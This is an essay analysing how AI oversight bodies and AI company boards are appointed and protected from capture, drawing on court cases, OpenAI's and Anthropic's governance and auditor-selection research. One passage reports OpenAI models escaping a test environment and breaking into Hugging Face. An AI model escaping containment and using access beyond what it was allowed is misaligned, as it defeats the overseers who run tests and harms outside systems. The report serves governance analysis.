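On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company had refused the day before his announcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A government lawyer later conceded that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. But on 3 March the defence department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

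The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that the model would not do military work. Courts disagreed about that fear. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of the Pentagon's supply chain risk designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it was calling a saboteur (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington found the fear reasonable and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani,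 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

In mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic had to take the models offline for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes the order to fears about cyberattacks. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) accepts that the government had reason to worry about such attacks, but objects that the order was opaque, rested on no published standard and appeared to single out one company. The last objection is the weakest, because officials soon put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, informal negotiations ended the restrictions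 on both companies.

Political appointees made both decisions, and outsiders had no published test to check the stated reasons against. A new oversight body could have told the public what Anthropic's models were able to do, but it could not, and should not, have stopped the Pentagon from choosing its own suppliers.

For years the favourite design for an AI oversight body was an independent commission. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one to license AI, and industry leaders told Congress they supported the idea. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the members of such a commission from dismissal by the president, which leaves four designs.

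| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Easiest way to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | The president or a cabinet secretary | The same people, at will | Replace the head, or threaten to |
| Body reporting to the legislature | Legislative leaders, or an official they trust | The legislature | Win a majority, then fill seats or cut the budget |
| Licensed verification organisations | Their own boards or owners | The same, but government can withdraw the licence | Choose a lenient tester, or license only friendly ones |
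| Self-regulatory organisation | Member companies and the board itself | The board | Block its independent members |

### An executive agency bound by procedure

Congress can still control how an agency makes a decision, even if it cannot protect the official who makes it. A statute could require the agency to publish its standard in advance, apply it to every company with a comparable model, give notice and written reasons, and release a summary of each test by a deadline. Under such a statute, the Commerce Department would have had to name the test that Fable 5 failed in June and report how OpenAI's models did on it.

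Courts can enforce procedures like these. When Judge Lin first blocked the Pentagon's designation in March, she found that Anthropic had probably been entitled to notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the department had skipped steps Congress required, including considering less drastic measures. Neither finding depended on whether the president could dismiss Hegseth.

A publication deadline also makes dismissal less useful. If the law requires a summary within 30 days, a minister who dismisses the head on day five to block it needs a replacement willing to break the law. But the minister can still influence which models the agency tests and how thoroughly it tests them. Courts also defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court's ruling shows. A new head can also learn to write better reasons for the same decision.

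Thomas would build an agency of this kind out of CAISI. He would move CAISI's testing of models before release to a new supervisor in the Commerce Department and leave its standards work with NIST. He accepts that the supervisor's attitude "will always track the party in power".

### A body that reports to the legislature

*Slaughter* left some room for bodies that investigate and inform on behalf of Congress, though National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) describes that room as narrow. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a commission with members chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce election law but could gather information. Congress could therefore probably choose the members of an AI testing board itself, as long as the board only tested models and reported the results.

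The closest existing example is the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one and the Senate confirms. The term is 15 years and not renewable. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on listed grounds. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The Comptroller General has some of the strongest protection in American government but very little power to give orders. This arrangement would suit an AI oversight body that takes measurements and leaves decisions to others.

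The party that controls Congress could capture the board. Giving both parties the same number of seats would prevent this, but could produce deadlocks like those at the Federal Election Commission. The board would also depend on others for access to models. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but routine access before release would need a separate law, which the executive branch would have to enforce.

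### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed or accredited by government, that assesses AI systems or their developers. Supporters usually argue that private bodies can pay higher salaries and change their methods faster than a government agency. Wilf-Townsend adds that they can reduce political interference. A minister can pressure an agency's head every day, but the government decides on a tester's five-year licence only when it comes up for renewal, if the law makes early withdrawal difficult. He also expects independent testers to give the public an informed second opinion when the executive declares a model unsafe.

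His argument holds even for people who don't want lighter regulation. If a few AI companies come to dominate the economy, a government may favour its national champions as readily as it punishes companies it dislikes, and an outside tester could expose that favouritism too.

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, argues that commissioners' independence was always partly an illusion because they still had reasons to please the president. He would have competing private testers assess models against thresholds set by Congress or by regulation and report to CAISI. Elected politicians would then decide what to do about the results. Congress, the states and the public could all act on the same findings, so no administration could suppress them.

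The weak point in Freedman's design is CAISI. He writes that a tester that loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but someone has to decide whether a tester is still independent. If CAISI decides, a commerce secretary who cannot dismiss a stubborn tester can replace CAISI's director with someone who will withdraw the tester's accreditation. The formal process Wilf-Townsend suggests before termination would help, especially if a court could review the reasons.

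In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Connecticut's new law creates a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. According to Freedman, Virginia has also passed a bill on independent verification, and a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, explicitly mentions such organisations. How well these arrangements work will depend heavily on who picks the auditors.

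### Who should pick the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat used to let polluting factories choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years, in an experiment with 473 plants that they published in 2013. In a randomly chosen group of 233 plants, they changed four things:

- a lottery assigned each plant its auditor;
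- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool;
- technicians measured a random sample of the readings again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, whereas repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

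The experiment did not isolate the lottery's effect, because the four changes took effect together. It also tested pressure from the companies under inspection, not from ministers. But both kinds of pressure work in much the same way, since an auditor who depends on someone for the next job has a reason to report what that person wants to hear. The results are good evidence against letting anyone with a stake in the findings choose the overseer, whether a company or a government.

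Whoever chooses the tester can also bias the result without anyone lying. Suppose five honest AI testers use different methods, and their chances of failing a borderline model are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The developer would pick the tester with a 10 per cent chance of failing it, while a minister with a grudge against the developer would pick the tester with a 90 per cent chance. If a lottery chose the tester, the model's overall chance of failing would be 50 per cent, and neither the developer nor the minister could change that.

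Choosing testers by lottery requires enough competent candidates, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Smoke is also much easier to re-measure than a model's ability to deceive its testers. If only two organisations are good enough, it would be better for both to test every important model and publish any disagreement.

### A self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation sets and enforces rules for an industry that funds and partly runs it, usually under a public regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives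 of open-source developers, and most of its money would come from industry. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Hassabis does not explain who would choose the board.

The Trump administration considered a similar plan, but Claims Journal (2026) reported that its funding and the SEC's role were unclear. A draft executive order then stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises a report by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

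Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the companies do not appear to have published any rules for choosing the board. 李 reports that the people under discussion for senior posts include former advisers to both Trump and Biden and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the working group had not approached all of them. The companies would still be picking their own overseers, even if a bipartisan list may reassure politicians. The lack of government oversight would make the authority hard for a president to capture but easy for its founders to control. The head of Cohere, a Canadian rival, has already accused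 the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Thomas has written the most detailed rules for an AI board of this kind. Developers would elect the industry members, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. An independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but would not have to confirm one.

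Thomas requires both sides to approve independent members so that the industry respects them, but this rule gives the companies a way to take over the board. FINRA's board has twelve public members and ten from industry. If the new board were the same size, five of the ten industry members could block any candidate. With five-year terms, an average of 2.4 independent seats would fall vacant each year, so after about fifteen months of blocking, the board would have nine independent members and ten from industry. A president who controlled the supervising agency could help the industry members by vetoing candidates. Thomas's rules therefore need a deadline after which someone neutral fills the seat.

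*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, is a broader critique published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It represents only its authors' views. It likens a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers before the 2008 financial crisis were the companies they rated. It also warns that the public members of FINRA's board can acquire conflicts of interest over time, even while they remain a majority. It proposes dividing the work so that no industry money goes into defining what counts as safe, companies pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public run the evaluations. Each company would also have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

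In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) doubts that a private regulator could stay independent of government for long. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. The courts also limit a private regulator's independence, because a private body that can force companies out of business needs close government supervision to be constitutional. In 2024 an appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

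Government control over appointments also carries a legal risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is legally a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down its members' strong protection against dismissal. Courts could treat an AI oversight body the same way if the government appointed its board.

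Frazier would replace the single regulator with several small private ones, each under an agency that knows the subject. A regulator for cyber risks might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. A government would have to capture several bodies instead of one, but companies could look for the most lenient regulator. CISA's long period without a permanent director also suggests that some of the supervising agencies would be weak.

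### Where the law allows protected regulators

*Slaughter* concerns the US president's constitutional powers, so it does not bind American states or other countries. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a report for California's governor proposed emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors for AI companies. If California created a board to run such a system, the state could protect board members from dismissal as far as the state constitution allowed, although Congress might override the board's powers.

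In Britain, Parliament can protect any official through an ordinary act, which no court can strike down. It has done this for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts. The finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its leaders. The forecasts are often unwelcome to ministers, who still control taxes and spending. This arrangement would suit the AI Security Institute, which says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A later Parliament could remove the protection by a simple majority, but would have to do so in public.

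The EU Court of Justice has protected the independence of Latvia's central bank governor and Hungary's data protection commissioner, but since 1958 it has also limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to separate bodies. In 2014 it upheld the EU financial markets regulator's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, because the law set precise conditions. An EU agency could therefore probably have a protected head and enforce a fixed risk threshold, but not decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

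If a public regulator's leaders can be protected from political pressure, private bodies lose the advantage over it that Wilf-Townsend and Thomas value most. Private bodies can still offer higher pay and faster hiring, but a protected public board could get both benefits by hiring private testers while still deciding who tests what.

### A specification for a five-member board

The rules below are for such a board in a country with a parliament and courts that allow protected regulators. The right-hand column names a failure each rule is meant to prevent.

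| Rule | Failure |
|---|---|
| The board tests AI models and publishes the results. Ministers decide on release under a separate law. | Regulators choosing how much risk the public should bear |
| The government fills one seat, the opposition one, and a selection panel three. Nobody can veto another's choice. | Hungary's majority rejecting opposition nominees |
| The national science academy, the audit office and the senior judges each name one member of the panel. | Ministers picking the panel that screens candidates |
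| Members must have expertise in testing or auditing. None may have worked for a minister or party in the past three years. | Fenn, the minister's adviser, passing every nuclear eligibility test |
| At most two may come from AI companies, and not from the same one. They sell their shares, stay out of their old employer's cases for three years, and wait a year before rejoining the industry. | Tanaka's payments, and regulators who soften in their final year |
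| Members serve a single seven-year term. One term ends every 1.4 years. | Governments refusing to reappoint heads who resist them |
| Dismissal, suspension and demotion from the chair all require a listed reason and a court's approval in advance. The board can sue. | Keen losing her presidency, and Slaughter being out of office while she sued |
| If a seat is empty for 60 days, the panel fills it by lot from a published list. | The US election regulator losing its quorum |
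| A levy on AI developers, fixed by formula for five years, goes into a common pool. | Congress cancelling public broadcasting's money |
| A lottery assigns outside testers, and the board repeats one test in five. | Gujarat's auditors pleasing the factories that hired them |
| The board publishes a summary of every test within 30 days. A minister can delay one for 90 days by a signed order, but a parliamentary committee sees the full result. | CAISI's halt to publication |
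| Any successor body must keep the members until their terms end. | Slovakia replacing its broadcaster to remove the leadership |

Three of the five members make a quorum, and three votes make a majority when everyone votes. The government therefore needs two allies besides its own appointee, and it can get them only through the panel or by winning over sitting members. If both members from industry stay out of a case, the other three can still decide it, but only if no seat is empty, which is why the deadline for filling vacancies is so short. The first five members would serve 3, 4.4, 5.8, 7.2 and 8.6 years, so that terms end at even intervals from the start and no one is appointed for only a few months.

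A replacement for a member who left early would serve the rest of the term and, unlike a Federal Reserve governor in that position, could not be reappointed. If less than two years remained, the replacement's appointment would also cover the next full term. Someone who took over with 18 months left would therefore serve eight and a half years, with no reappointment decision in between for a politician to exploit.

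The rules are stricter about political work than about work in industry. Dahl, the engineer from Larkfield, could join at once, but Fenn would have to wait. The rules differ because Larkfield's interest is greatest in tests of its own models, while a government may care about the result of any test. The stricter rule means the board loses some people who understand how ministers use its findings.

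Suppose the minister from the earlier example wants to buy an AI model for hospitals, and the board finds that it fails a safety test. She cannot dismiss the members, choose a friendlier tester or withhold the summary for more than about four months. She can still buy the model, but she has to explain why. Her best chance of avoiding this is to influence the panel years in advance, or to change the law if her party has the votes.

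An American version would have to work for Congress. The two parties' leaders could choose one member each, and the other three could be chosen by the Comptroller General, who already appoints the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. The Comptroller General would also have the power to dismiss members for the listed reasons. Everything else in the table could stay much the same, except that the board could not compel a company to hand over a model. Congress would have to create a duty to do so separately and leave the executive to enforce it. If the Commerce Department chose not to enforce it against a favoured company, the board would have no model from that company to test.

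## How the boards of AI companies are chosen and removed

If the government won't make a company hand over its models, the company's directors may be the only overseers who can stop a dangerous release. A board is not strictly an oversight body, because it runs the company it watches, but its independence, like an oversight body's, depends on who picks its members and who can remove them.

Chief executives, investors and governments can all put pressure on directors, though only government control would be political capture. Company law gives directors little protection from this pressure. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are incorporated, holders of a majority of the votes can normally dismiss a director without giving a reason. The main exception is for boards with staggered terms, where shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the company's charter provides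 otherwise. A company that wants its directors to put safety above profit therefore has to give the power to elect and remove them to someone other than ordinary shareholders.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was that of the non-profit that controlled the company at the time. Its directors chose their own successors and investors could not remove them, so on paper they had better protection than most regulators. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

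*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that within four days of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, he was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also hoped to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody had the legal power to dismiss the directors, but the staff could leave them in charge of a company with almost no employees. Staggered terms or for-cause protection would not have kept the directors in office, because they agreed to resign.

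The board was also unusually small. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so four votes out of six were enough to dismiss Altman. A board of nine would have needed a fifth vote. One of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, changed sides within days and signed the employees' letter.

Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement at OpenAI are poor evidence that commercial interests overrode a safety decision. An outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The aftermath is more worrying. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the change of board, though some may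 have had other reasons.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors.

The change needed the acceptance of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions in return. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity on safety and security issues. Under OpenAI's first proposal, the campaign says, directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

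The agreements also protect the Foundation's control over appointments. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) restricts some changes to the company's charter and bylaws. It also restricts the company's power to create new shares that vote on directors, except for one class that it can use in acquisitions. Without such limits, the company could dilute the Foundation's rights while leaving them in place, much as a government can outnumber a board's existing members by adding seats.

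The main weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards. If the Foundation used its power to dismiss the company's directors, it would therefore mostly be dismissing its own. Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for directors in this position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

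For most of the first year, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was the only director on the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, and in September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had led safety work at CAISI's predecessor. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two other new directors had joined both boards, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. OpenAI's website profiles both banks as customers, so Vélez and Vince may have a conflict of interest.

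OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. His testimony is useful evidence that the committee is independent in practice, but he is describing his own committee, and the public does not know when or why it intervened.

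The committee can intervene only if someone tells it about a problem, so protecting directors from dismissal is of little use if the company decides what they learn. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The campaign Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee knew about these earlier warnings, and no evidence that its members, who all work part-time, have dedicated staff.

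OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares publicly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's control over directors and the committee's power to halt releases would remain in place after the listing.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of that vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

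Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power to elect company directors gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier design in which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. Since February 2026, they have had the right to elect four of seven.

Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares began trading on 19 November. The listing did not affect the trust's seats, but it changed who controls the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, explains that ordinary shareholders previously elected two of these directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders' share now decides all three elections, so the listing in effect moved a seat from investors to the founders.

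The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in late October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force that autumn, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so by leaving a seat empty the trust had given him the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed.

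A further rule weakens the trust's majority even when all the seats are full. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, says that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without risking a veto. The committee can also challenge the trust if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. This gives the director some protection from the trustees but makes their control over the board less secure.

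Anthropic's nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules usually require such a committee to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The trust is intended to limit management's power, but this exemption has let an executive join the committee that can challenge the trust.

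### Who chooses the trustees

The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, so a majority could drop a dissenting colleague within a year. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in June 2026. He needs his colleagues' approval every year to remain a trustee, whereas his term as a Federal Reserve governor was 14 years.

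Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the four trustees in October 2026 were Bernanke, a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.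 *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Technical knowledge therefore matters less for trustees than for testers, but trustees still have to judge whether a director understands the technology.

### Changing the rules at Anthropic

Anthropic's original trust included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. The company charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust when loops examined it in early October 2026, so any such power had to be in the unpublished agreement. After reading Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could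 overrule the trust.

If he is right, the trust protects the company against outside investors much better than against its own leaders. Employees would have the decisive role in a dispute between the trustees and the founders, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Many of them own shares, so they would have money at stake.

If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow down an investor who bought enough shares to win elections, but the trust would still choose most of the directors.

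### Investors without votes and founders with most of them

Investors without votes still have influence. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares, and their contracts set conditions for when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. But in 2023, when Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, its offer to hire OpenAI's staff mattered more than a vote would have.

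Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can therefore replace directors who oppose him.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation | The trust elects four; the founders' share decides three | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes |
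| Who chooses the electors | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors | Nobody; the votes come with his shares |
| Main threat to independence | The same people sit on both boards | Empty seats, and founders allied with employees | The chief executive can replace the board |
| Who can change the rules | The company, within limits agreed with two states | Several groups together; the founders and employees on one reading | Zuckerberg can win most votes alone |

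An advantage of founder control is that everyone knows whom to blame. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar argument for presidential control, but Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg the way voters can replace a president. His control also protects Meta's safety work from impatient investors while he supports it, but does not protect that work if he changes his mind.

Investors reasonably object to overseers they cannot remove. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board keep control of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and boycotts followed. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board could do whatever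 it wanted, "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever".

The loss is hard to attribute to the ice cream brand alone, because Unilever's failed bid for a consumer health business also hurt its shares in January 2022. The board was also less secure than Fried suggests. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company despite the board's objections, and in 2025 the brand's new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair. Fried's objection would still apply to a board that made costly decisions for no good reason. But an AI company's safety directors must sometimes be able to make decisions that cost its owners money, or they could never stop a profitable release.

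### Government influence on appointments

Several people with ties to President Trump have joined the boards of AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to have chosen him, and he is one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Meta appointed Dana White, a sports executive and friend of Trump's, in January 2025. Three months later it added Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. She left the board that December and then became Meta's president.

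These appointments are weak evidence of political capture because the companies made them themselves. A company may want a director whom officials trust, and former officials can have useful experience. Liddell's appointment evidently didn't protect Anthropic, since the Pentagon moved to cut the company off from military contractors later the same month.

Trump has also publicly demanded personnel changes at companies that supply AI developers. In August 2025 he said that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, must resign because of his ties to China. About two weeks later, the government agreed to take a stake of nearly 10 per cent in Intel, and Tan kept his job. The government did not get a board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These terms limit its direct influence over appointments, but its votes also help the existing leaders against other shareholders,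 and those leaders know that Trump once demanded Tan's resignation.

In September 2025, Trump called on Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, to fire Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, who had been deputy attorney general under Joe Biden. The demand had no legal force, but Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also influenced appointments when they made OpenAI add a director who served only on the Foundation's board. But they published the requirement, explained its purpose and let OpenAI choose the person. A government that states a general rule in this way has much less opportunity to select directors for loyalty than one that names the person it wants dismissed.

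### Safety teams and auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment with the White House. Each promised internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, third-party evaluations, and an independent board committee to review reports on the controls. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

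A White House task force began setting a timetable for these promises. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

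Duball describes no rule on who can pick or dismiss the auditors. Unless the companies agree otherwise, management can do both, which gives it the same power over its auditors as Gujarat's factories had over theirs. Management can normally also appoint and dismiss the safety teams.

The planned board committees could help, but their independence will depend on who elects the board. OpenAI could use the Foundation's existing committee, which has authority over releases. Both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee appear to have been chosen by the trust. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace any director, even one with no other ties to the company.

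American law already has a better procedure for financial auditors. In a listed company, a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must normally tell the public within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements about the accounts. Applying the same rules to safety auditors would make an unjustified dismissal hard to hide, though it would not prevent one. AI companies could adopt these rules voluntarily, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

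### Whether safety staff need an agency's protections

Caputo argues that AI companies should give their internal safety staff some of the protections that independent agencies have. He uses OpenAI's structure in 2024 as his example. A technical team measured the models' dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and members had no formal protection against dismissal. The group could dismiss a warning and recommend doing nothing. The board was therefore supposed to check the chief executive using information from people he had appointed.

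Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments to these groups, that members be protected from dismissal, and that the groups' money come from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could deliver AI's benefits sooner. He thinks companies need outside regulation in any case. His article predates *Slaughter*, but that ruling does not bind companies. They can still give their safety staff protection from dismissal that Congress can no longer give most commissioners.

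| Protection | How a company could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Members of the safety group serve three years, with a third leaving each year | Management can close the whole group |
| Dismissal only by outside trustees | The bylaws require the trustees' consent | A court may award money instead of the job |
| Separate funding | A fund covers pay and testing for several years | The company still owns the models and most of the computers |
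| Approval by a second institution | The board confirms the head of safety | The chief executive may control the board |

Staggered terms would carry over fairly well from public agencies to companies. If a group's members all rotate every year, the chief executive can replace everyone within twelve months. Three-year terms would slow this down and preserve more experience. But the company would also need a rule against abolishing the group, because a company can reorganise its staff much more easily than a legislature can close an agency. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to study the control of superintelligent AI, less than a year after announcing it.

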